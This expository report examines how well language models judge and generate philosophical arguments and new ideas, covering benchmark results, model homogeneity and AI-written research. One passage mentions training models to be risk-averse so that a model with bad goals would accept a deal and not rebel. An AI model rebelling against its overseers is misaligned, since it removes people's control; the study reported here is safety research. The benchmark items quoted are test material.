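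A crucial consideration against a plan would score close to 1 on this product, so the dataset tests something close to what the search requires, but two of its rules weaken the match. Raters read positions literally, and a critique of a claim that the text doesn't make gets a centrality of 0. If a text says only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, this rule gives a 0 to the reply that the more resistant system elects more extremists, though that might be decisive for a country choosing a system. Raters also judge each critique as if they had never thought of it before, so an objection that everyone knows can score as high as a new one. Doing well on the dataset therefore shows that a model can recognise a sound objection to a stated argument, but not whether it would notice that an objection is new or that the argument addresses the wrong question.

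### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One test item shows how a model can go wrong on a very short argument. Its position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises, which philosophers have long disputed. The first premise is that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and the second is that all of her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises look like plain statements of fact.

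One critique of an argument is that its first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, gave it 0.9 overall and full marks for correctness.

The humans were right. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations, just as someone can believe in ghosts when there are none. The "ought" is part of the belief, which the premise doesn't assert. Opus 4 wrote that the premise describes what someone believes, but then treated the content of the belief as if the premise had asserted it, and called this a well-known fallacy.

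Another critique in the dataset identifies the real flaw, which is in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The premise is therefore a moral claim, even though it looks like a claim about her reliability. The same three raters scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

Cooper and colleagues call Opus 4's answer a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes. The bad critique may also have misled the model because its conclusion, that the argument fails to get from facts to morals, is correct and its reason sounds familiar. Someone using a model to screen candidate considerations should expect it to be weakest on arguments like this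 critique, where the conclusion is plausible but the reason is wrong.

### Scoring the models

To compare many models, Cooper and colleagues use a measure called the weighted pairwise ranking error. They take two critiques of the same position and check whether the model puts them in the same order as the expert. If it does, the error is zero. If it reverses them, the error is the gap between the expert's two overall scores, so a reversal costs more when the expert saw a big difference. A tie costs half the gap. In symbols, let r₁ and r₂ be the expert's scores, with r₁ greater than r₂, and let m₁ and m₂ be the model's scores for the same two critiques. Then

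error = 0 if m₁ > m₂,

error = (r₁ − r₂) / 2 if m₁ = m₂,

error = r₁ − r₂ if m₁ < m₂.

They average the errors over all pairs of critiques of one position, then average the results over all positions. Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. The model reverses only the top two, so the three errors are 0.4, 0 and 0, and the average is about 0.13. If the expert had scored the top two at 0.45 and 0.43, the error for that pair would have been only 0.02. A gap that small may be noise in the expert's scores.

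This measure depends only on the order in which a model ranks the critiques, not on whether its scores are too high or too low overall. Models were better at ranking critiques than at judging how good each one was. On squared error, a more familiar measure, only a few of the leading models beat a rule that gives every critique the dataset's average score of a little over 0.3.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080 over 856 pairs. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090, the older GPT-4o scored 0.146, and random ratings scored 0.173. Random ratings reverse about half the pairs, so a judge who reversed every pair would score about 0.35. On that scale, GPT-5 got roughly 23% of the comparisons wrong, weighted by importance, and Opus 4.1 got about 26% wrong. The margins of error, about 0.016 either way, are too wide to show which of these two is the better judge. But newer and larger models generally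 did better than older and smaller ones, even though Cooper and colleagues had worried that training models to please people might spoil this pattern.

Extra "thinking", a mode in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, hardly helped. It improved Opus 4.1's score from 0.090 to 0.086, left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 0.111 and worsened Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, this weakens Finnveden's hope that methods which work on checkable questions will also work on uncheckable ones. But the prompt told every model to think step by step, so the experiment compares two amounts and styles of reasoning and can't show that reasoning is useless.

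### How far the experts agree

These scores mean little if the experts' ratings are arbitrary, so Cooper and colleagues checked how well the raters agreed. They mostly used a second measure, a weighted average of the gaps between two raters' scores, with half the weight on the overall score. On the 209 critiques that both Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208. Two other raters also came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did.

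Four people then rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours, under instructions to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, their ratings were between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the group's final average, and GPT-5's were 0.169 away. This comparison favors the humans, because their final ratings went into the average. After the discussion, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. On one critique, people who disagreed about whether its conclusion was true ended up agreeing closely about its strength, which supports rating arguments instead of conclusions.

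Most of the large disagreements between raters came from reading the texts differently. Others came from different views about what a rater should take for granted. For example, one critique targets the position that choosing an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. Many people find this view compelling at first, but philosophers know of serious problems with it. The raters didn't always agree on how much those problems should count against the critique.

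In three cases the raters' scores stayed far apart. In one, the position was that lacking money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique was that it is strange to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Three raters gave the critique 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall, but Cooper gave it 0.35.

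Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the ranking compares models with her ratings alone, so a model that agreed with the other three raters about freedom rather than with her would have lost points. The raters are also a small group of collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. The dataset measures agreement with careful people who share many interests and perhaps many intuitions. Finding out how much of that agreement comes from the quality of the arguments would require raters from other traditions.

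Another weakness is that a model could do fairly well by recognising from the style who wrote a critique, without following the argument. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves are almost always strong. The raters didn't see the source either, but they could often guess it.

### Later models and a larger dataset

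The models in that ranking date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are better. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post about training models on the same ratings, Claude Opus 4.8 has an error of 0.050 when it reasons before answering and 0.065 when it answers immediately. Both are lower than GPT-5's 0.080, although Opus was tested on a different, smaller set of critiques. The gap between Opus's two scores also suggests that some written reasoning helps on these questions, compared with none.

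The post also reports how Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, scored the critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or less. It gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones, but to only 10% of the human-written ones. Models' preference for model-written text could explain part of this gap. The selection of critiques could also explain part of it, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately included some model-written ones that automatic judges had overrated.

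The researchers then trained the small model on a few hundred of the expert's ratings. In the longest run, its error on unseen critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053. In shorter runs, most of the gains remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised wording. Such a large improvement from so few ratings is encouraging for Forethought's proposal to collect human judgements now. But the model learned mostly one person's standards, and the researchers expect that another model trained to score well with this one would exploit its weaknesses, as Goodhart's law predicts.

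*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, now called LMCA, with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. These scores can't be compared directly with the error rates from 2025.

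Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two other tests in a single index, with LMCA counting for 60%. One of the others measures consistency, such as whether a model avoids saying that A and B together are more probable than A alone. A model can pass this test and still be wrong if it reasons consistently from bad starting points. The other, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory that have right answers, mostly about situations in which an agent's choice gives information about what copies of it will do. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40% of these right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%. Another 130 questions, about which decision theory a model prefers, have no right answers and don't count towards the score.

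As of 10 August 2026, the highest overall score on the index was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will stop distinguishing the best models in about a year. Models now make almost no errors on the decision-theory questions with known answers, but even the best still fall well short of expert agreement on rated arguments. One would expect models to acquire the skills in this order if training depends on checkable feedback, though differences in test difficulty could produce the same result.

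Other researchers have begun using the tests to look for side effects of training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to prefer modest, safe rewards to large, risky ones, hoping that a model with bad goals would then accept a deal with people instead of rebelling. They tested the models on LMCA and DTBench and found that the training left their reasoning largely unchanged. The study covers one kind of training on fairly small models, so it is only weak evidence about whether safety training in general makes models worse at questioning accepted ideas.

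The index's scores all measure how well models judge arguments. LMCA can also test how well models write arguments. One model writes a new critique, and another rates it with the help of the experts' ratings of existing critiques. Cooper and colleagues say these automatic ratings are fairly accurate, but they don't yet include them in the index.

### The Counterexample Game

Philosophy students sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another finds a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it. The models had to produce objections as well as respond to them, so the experiment tests both generation and judgement.

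The experiment used 20 concepts, including friend, game, expert, lying and forgiving. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each. One model instance then described a concrete case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition, and the two steps repeated. In one set of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 did both steps for 10 rounds, producing 1,200 cycles of counterexample and revision. In another set, three models from different companies took random turns for 50 rounds, producing 6,000 cycles. In half of the runs the models saw the whole history, and in the other half they saw only the current definition.

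A good counterexample shows that a definition is too broad or too narrow. One definition was that a game is an activity done for fun. A model described a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Poker is still a game, so the definition is too narrow, and all five human raters accepted the objection. Another definition was that neighbours live close to each other. A model described a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. The raters rejected this because two miles can be close in the countryside.

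The five raters were Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy. They judged 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of Opus 4.5's games, without knowing which round each came from. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same counterexamples. In one case a model argued that children's make-believe is a game without fixed rules. Four of the five humans said that make-believe without rules isn't a game, but Opus accepted the objection, appealing to psychologists and game theorists.

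The humans often disagreed with each other as well. Drucker and Mahowald measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For pairs of humans it ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, which is low to fair. Opus and the majority of the humans agreed on 68% of the items. Chance alone would have given about 45%, so kappa was 0.42. This doesn't show that Opus judged as well as the humans did, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's opinion and so is easier to agree with. Of the 300 individual human judgements, 108 differed from Opus's verdict, and in 96 of those the human rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted.

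Those figures imply that Opus agreed with about 84 of the humans' roughly 96 acceptances (88%), but with only about 108 of their roughly 204 rejections (53%). Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 1 candidate consideration in 100 is sound. From 1,000 candidates, a judge with these rates would accept about 9 sound ones and 466 unsound ones. People would still have to check nearly half of the candidates, and only about 1 in 54 of those would be sound. The rates are rough because the raters disagreed among themselves, and they may differ for crucial considerations because the test used counterexamples to definitions.

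Part of the problem may be easier to fix than it looks because, as with the rated arguments, Opus was better at ranking counterexamples than at deciding which ones were good enough. The raters also scored each counterexample's importance from 1 to 5, and Opus's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the humans' combined scores. A user could ask a model only for a ranking and read from the top, or set a stricter cutoff after comparing some of its verdicts with an expert's.

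In the long games, Opus, which judged most of the results, rated 69% of its own first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those in the last five rounds. In the games with three models, the rate fell from 48% to 9% over 50 rounds. Since Opus was about twice as generous as the humans, the true figures are probably lower. Definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. Seeing the history made almost no difference. Drucker and Mahowald found that models tended to repair a definition by adding another exception to a list. Models also repeatedly added and removed some conditions. For example, whether an expert must understand principles changed about four times in a typical game.

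An invalid counterexample does more harm in this game than a wasted turn, because the next model repairs a fault that wasn't there. The same thing could happen to someone who uses a model to climb one of Bostrom's deliberation ladders. If the model must always supply another objection, it will supply bad ones after the good ones run out, and the person will change their plan in response. This is a reason to let the model answer that it has found nothing, and to check each objection before asking for the next.

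Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the same game, so nobody knows whether humans would do better over 50 rounds. They note that philosophers have improved their accounts of concepts such as causation, but over much longer periods. The models weren't trained between rounds, so the experiment doesn't test Forethought's idea of self-play, but it does show that having copies of a model criticise each other isn't enough. More capable models may do better, since Opus 4.5's games had a higher share of valid counterexamples than the games among the three mostly older models.

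### A competition for AI-written essays

Philosophers will soon be able to judge longer work in the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are organising with funding from Forethought. The competition accepts essays on any philosophical topic until 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Each entrant may submit up to three original essays. An AI has to generate most of each essay, but people may guide it to some extent, and a report on how the entrant produced the essay has to accompany it.

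According to *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the contest's organisers aim to gauge AI's philosophical abilities in a way that is transparent to the philosophical community. The judges include David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, and Hilary Greaves, who works on ethics and on how to set priorities for doing good. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can share out another $5,000 for creative methods.

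Unlike the datasets, the competition will have judges read whole essays on questions that the entrants or their models chose, so the judges can reward original ideas as well as sound objections. They will also be a larger and more varied group of philosophers than the people who rated the critiques. But an excellent winner would show only what AI can do at its best with a person choosing among its drafts. If an entrant generated 200 essays and submitted the best one, the entrant's judgement would account for much of the result. The judges will also know that every essay is mainly AI-written, and the announcement mentions no human-written essays for comparison. Originality may be hard to judge too, as Bradford Saad found in the 2024 competition.

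For these reasons, the entrants' reports on their methods could be more useful than the ranking. If a winner used a model's first draft, a foundation could do the same right away, but if the winner discarded 199 drafts, the foundation would also need someone who could tell which one to keep.

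## Experiments on whether models generate new and varied ideas

An entrant who generates 200 essays and submits the best one gains little from the extra drafts if they all make the same point. The tests in the previous section mostly measured how well models judge arguments. Researchers have also tested whether models' ideas are new and whether a thousand answers contain many different ideas or repeat a few. These experiments used research proposals, short stories and business decisions instead of crucial considerations, so applying the results to the search for them requires some further argument.

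### Research ideas judged blind

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from a model with ideas from experts in natural language processing. They paid 49 experts $300 each to write one idea within ten days, on a topic chosen from a list of seven. For each expert's idea, a system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated one on the same topic. A model then rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell which ideas came from the model were right half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 reviews without knowing the source of each idea, scoring novelty, feasibility and other qualities from 1 to 10.

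Reviewers scored the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20 (p < 0.05). The reviewers scored the model's ideas slightly lower on feasibility, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real.

Each expert wrote one idea, and may have saved better ones for their own work, whereas the system generated 4,000 candidates per topic and chose among them. Each prompt contained ten papers drawn at random from a larger set on the topic, the titles of the ideas so far, and an instruction not to repeat them. The model mostly repeated itself anyway. After a program removed near-duplicates, only about 5% of the candidates remained, or roughly 200 per topic. The true rate of repetition may be somewhat lower than 95%, because all the candidates followed one format, which makes such a program more likely to count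 different ideas as duplicates.

The model was bad at predicting the review scores of real conference papers, but when it saw one accepted and one rejected paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The system therefore ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs. Cooper and colleagues found the same advantage of ranking over scoring with arguments. Even so, when Si picked 49 ideas by hand from the same candidates, only 17 matched the system's choices.

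Reviewers of a proposal can only guess whether it will work. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out ideas from both sources, and reviewers judged the finished projects. These reviewers found weaknesses that had been overlooked at the idea stage, when reviewers tended to assume that a proposed method would be effective. With experimental results in hand, they judged those instead, and they held the experiments to a higher standard of rigour. The people who carried out the projects made some changes to the ideas, but these explain only a small part of the gap, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how the first study led to the follow-up. In six of the AI ideas, for example, they replaced a planned evaluation by people with an automatic one.

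This is a strong reason not to rely on readers' first impressions of a crucial consideration. Nobody gets feedback on an argument about the next billion years, so a foundation's staff will always be in the same position as the reviewers who had only the proposal and tended to assume it would work.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Even if each idea is good, a collection of them may have little variety. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an online experiment in which some people wrote short stories alone and others could get story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories by people with access to the model's ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among less creative writers. But these stories also resembled each other more than the stories people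 wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but writers collectively produce a narrower range of stories.

Foundations could face the same dilemma. Suppose 100 foundations each ask a model for a neglected priority and all get the same answer. That answer may be excellent advice for any one of them, but if they all follow it, the priority stops being neglected and the other problems they might have worked on get nothing.

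### How researchers measure sameness

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are, both within one model and between models. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot and chose 100 for the experiment. Each of 25 models answered each chosen question 50 times. The researchers used settings that made the models' word choices fairly random, so that the answers could vary.

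To compare two answers, they used a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the embeddings of two answers, then

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

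Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity of every pair among the 50 answers that one model gave to one question. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. When they compared different models' answers to the same question, the average similarity for any two models was between 0.71 and 0.82. They also pooled all 1,250 answers to a question, took the 50 that were most alike, and counted how many models had written them. On average, the 50 came from about eight models, but they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinct way of answering. In one case, two models in the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and self-help.

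Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated questions are the wrong comparison. Two people who answer the same question will write about the same subject in the same language, so their answers will be similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some homogeneity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests. Jiang and colleagues now say that this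 comparison only shows the scale.

The count of eight models is just as hard to interpret without a comparison. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Eight is between one and 22, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

Schaeffer and colleagues also avoided embeddings altogether. They asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. They summarised the variety with the effective number of comparisons,

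effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of comparison i. Two equally common comparisons give 2, and one that dominates gives a number close to 1. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the river's share was 85% and the effective number was 1.86. The critics therefore agree with Jiang and colleagues that the answers are highly concentrated. They dispute the description of the answers as two clusters, because the rest consist of many rare comparisons, and they dispute that anyone has shown models to be less varied than people.

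On the latter point, the river is an awkward example because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The models may repeat the most common human answer about as often as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to compare, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A match with human answers would reassure someone worried about human creativity, but not someone looking for neglected priorities, who wants ideas that most people don't have.

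### Rewording the question and asking for lists

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, on 12 topics with the same 15 models. In one prompt they told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and in another to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The embedding measures of variety rose sharply, and one more than tripled with the poet prompt.

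The effect on ideas was much smaller. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas only rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify also roughly doubled, to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the unusual answers were any good. A user who asks for originality may get prose that is much more unusual but contains only a few more ideas.

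Asking for a list looks more promising. Of the 750 answers about time, 132 offered several metaphors. The 617 single answers contained just 11 different comparisons, and another 26 appeared only in answers that offered several. Data from Jiang and colleagues show a similar pattern in 2,150 answers from 43 models. One model's 50 answers were brainstormed lists, and they raised the number of different comparisons from 78 to 144. A model can write "a river" every time it starts afresh, but in a list it has to follow "a river" with something else. Neither result comes from an experiment on lists, and most of the lists came from a few models, which may differ in other ways. Still, asking for 30 considerations in one answer takes almost no effort.

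### Trendslop

*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, which its researchers summarised in *Harvard Business Review*. In 15,000 simulations and scenarios, they asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two responses to a business dilemma, such as whether a firm should put long-term or short-term growth first, or whether it should use technology to replace workers or to assist them.

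The researchers expected the choices to vary if the models responded to each firm's situation, but the models usually favoured the same side, the fashionable one. They leaned towards long-term planning and technology that assists workers, and they treated "commoditization", in which a product becomes interchangeable with its rivals, as outdated. The researchers call this tendency trendslop and think models pick up such associations from their training text. ChatGPT sometimes refused to choose and recommended both options. Rewording the question or asking for the pros and cons often didn't change the preference.

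Agreement alone doesn't show that the advice was bad. If long-term growth is the right priority for nine out of ten of the firms described, a good adviser will recommend it nine times out of ten. The models were at fault only if they gave the same answer to the tenth firm, and Rogelberg gives no figures on how often they did. The researchers warn that a one-sentence justification can sound specific to a firm even when every firm gets the same recommendation, which is stronger evidence that the advice was bad.

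*A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025), which examined sustainability decisions, found models much more responsive to their instructions. Adding a description of the company's culture to the prompt substantially changed the models' answers, though the size of the change depended on the model. Unlike rewording, this gives the model new information about the firm. But a changed answer can also reflect a stereotype. The researchers note that models seem to assume a link between a competitive, market-oriented culture and environmental performance that some studies of real companies haven't found.

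In both studies, facts about the situation seem to change a model's recommendation more than phrasing does. Anyone who asks a model about a foundation's plans should therefore describe its money, staff and previous projects, then alter one of those facts to see whether the advice changes in a sensible direction.

### The debate about strategy

Some business scholars think these weaknesses matter little, because nobody should ask a model only once. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate in *Strategy Science* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), Felipe Csaszar argues that a system could generate millions of combinations of business models and markets, evaluate them automatically, and find good ones that people overlook. Chess programs did well by combining a rough evaluation of each position with an enormous search. One copy of a model could propose a plan, another could criticize it, and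 others could simulate competitors and customers. Csaszar cites a 2024 study he took part in, where experienced investors rated a model's business plans higher, on average, than plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading startup accelerator.

Other scholars object that a tool available to everyone can't give any one firm an advantage. Csaszar replies that the internet was also becoming widely available in 1995, yet a few firms, such as Amazon and Google, built something unusual with it. On this view, ideas come out similar because of how people use models. A firm with its own data and its own process for generating and filtering ideas would get different results from a firm that simply types in a question.

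Csaszar's comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because strategy has no rules that determine a winner. He accepts this, and wants researchers to create a comparable signal, for example by testing how well systems predict a product's success. Without one, a search through millions of plans will tend to find the ones that the evaluator overrates most, which is an example of Goodhart's law. He also recommends keeping people in charge where stakes are high and feedback is weak, as is the case in the search for crucial considerations.

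The investors rated ideas only on paper, just as the reviewers judged research ideas before anyone carried them out. Other tests gave more mixed results. According to the survey of earlier work in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), recent benchmarks show that leading models write coherent business strategies but struggle to respond to competitors and to set a firm apart from its rivals. People who work with a model may also lose focus. In INSEAD's *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, help from a model increased the number of alternatives that the students generated but reduced their strategic focus.

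Teppo Felin argues the opposite in the same debate, that AI cannot do strategy at all. He imagines a language model trained in 1633 on all the scientific text written until then. Asked about Galileo, it would describe the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun as delusional, because most of its training text did. Felin concludes that models can only recombine past ideas, whereas strategy needs causal theories about futures that haven't happened yet. Csaszar answers that people, too, learn only from past experience.

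Felin's example shows what the model would usually answer. But its training data in 1633 would have included Copernicus and Galileo, so a user who asked many times, or asked for the best case against the accepted view, might get heliocentrism as an answer. Whether that would work depends on how unlikely the model is to give that answer.

### Rare ideas and repeated questions

A language model chooses each next word partly at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. Any idea that a model can express therefore has some probability p of appearing in a single answer to a given prompt. If a person asks n times in separate conversations, then

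chance that the idea appears at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table gives the results for three invented values of p.

| Chance of the idea per answer | Chance that it appears in 1,000 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 3 million |

Asking a model for a thousand answers is a reasonable way to look for an idea that appears in 1 in 1,000 answers, but it is nearly useless for one that appears in 1 in 1,000,000. A different prompt that raises the rarer idea's probability to 1 in 1,000 helps as much as asking a thousand times more often. In Felin's example, a request for the strongest argument that the Earth moves might be such a prompt, but a person who can write it already has half the idea.

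A better prompt can also raise the proportion of accepted ideas that are sound, which asking more often can't do. With the judge from the earlier illustration, if 1 answer in 1,000 contains a sound new consideration, fewer than 1 in 100 accepted answers will be sound. If a better prompt raises that rate to 1 answer in 50, about 1 in 6 accepted answers will be sound.

Changing the model can help for the same reason. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the idea per question, another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, and nobody knows which is which. Putting all 1,000 questions to one model gives a 63% chance of seeing the idea if it is the better model and 0.1% if it is not. Splitting the questions equally gives a 39% chance either way. Splitting helps less if the models resemble each other, as Jiang and colleagues found, because an idea that is rare in one is then probably rare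 in the others. The resemblance also makes it less useful to check one model's answer with another.

The effect of changing the sources is harder to assess. Si and colleagues gave their model a different random set of papers for each prompt and still got about 5% distinct ideas, but all the papers were about the same topic. A macrostrategy researcher could instead supply material from unrelated fields, such as the history of insurance or the biology of parasites, and ask what each implies for the plan. None of the experiments here tested this, but it seems a better use of the next 1,000 prompts than repeating the same question, because new premises can lead a model to conclusions it would be very unlikely to reach without them.

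The real value of p is unknown for an idea nobody has had. When new answers stop adding new ideas, a person learns that this prompt is nearly exhausted with this model, but very little about how many considerations remain.

### From research and business to crucial considerations

The finding that models repeat themselves probably carries over best to macrostrategy, because it has held for research proposals, metaphors and answers to everyday questions. The problem may be worse there, since a few people wrote much of the literature. A model asked for considerations about the long-run future is likely to return Bostrom's, and a user who hasn't read Bostrom may think they are new.

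The result on novelty is harder to apply to crucial considerations. The experts in the study by Si and colleagues judged small projects that other people could carry out, in a field whose papers they knew. A crucial consideration may combine ethics, economics and biology, and few reviewers know all three well enough to say whether an idea is new. Reviewers could also easily mistake a strange claim for a deep one, and the ideation-execution study suggests that they would rate such claims too highly before seeing them tested.

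Business strategy, like the search, offers poor feedback, but the trendslop study tested choices between options that the researchers had already written down. A crucial consideration often adds an option or shows that the question was wrong. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the *Strategy Science* issue of the same name, describes strategic questions that range from forecasting a trend, through estimating the effect of an action and adapting a plan from another industry, to building a new causal model that makes a new goal possible. It predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Transferring Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder to another technology is like adapting a plan from another industry, and an AI model could plausibly do it now. Noticing for the first time that insects might matter morally is closer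 to building a new causal model, and no experiment described here tests anything like it.

Two existing designs could be adapted to do so. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) describes giving a model the earlier papers that a human research idea built on, then comparing the gaps that the model and the human found. Macrostrategy researchers could do the same with the reading that preceded a known discovery. The model's training data would have to exclude the discovery, which is now possible for some periods. Felin mentions a team at the University of Zurich that trained models only on texts from before a chosen date, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. Historians could list considerations that people recognised soon after one of those dates, ask the model for considerations a few thousand times, and count how often each listed one appears. That would give the first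 real values of p for the table.

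## What AI tools have produced in actual use

Until historians run such a test, the most direct evidence comes from people who already use AI tools in their research. Most of them use a model to draft text, criticise plans or summarise literature, which it can do well without finding a crucial consideration. A model has found one if it came up with a new idea that survived expert scrutiny well enough to change someone's priorities.

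These conditions rule out several things that could be mistaken for discoveries. If a philosopher supplies a thesis and a model writes it up, the idea came from the philosopher. The idea must also be new to the people who work on the question. A model might change a newcomer's plans by telling them that safety may matter more than speed, but Bostrom published that idea in 2003. Finally, a reader may admire a new argument for a week before finding its flaw.

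None of the tools below has clearly met all three conditions. A model may have met them without anyone reporting it, since people who change their plans after talking to a chatbot don't have to say so, and academics have some reasons not to.

### An article written mostly by Claude

In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of Claude's writing, corrected errors and approved the drafts. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a doctoral student. The journal names Goldstein as the author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements.

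The article therefore fails the first condition, though Claude did more than polish sentences. Goldstein developed only some of the arguments, so Claude presumably contributed others. The case shows that a closely supervised model can write most of an article that a philosophy journal will publish. But Jason Brennan, the editor-in-chief, called its publication an experiment, so he may have accepted it partly for reasons other than its quality.

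Later that month the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored work. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the policy, announced by associate editor Seth Lazar. The editors reason that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to share knowledge but few to identify talent. This reasoning would apply equally to an AI-written article that was correct and important. The ban is a loss for anyone searching for crucial considerations, because peer review is one of the few times experts go through a conceptual argument line by line.

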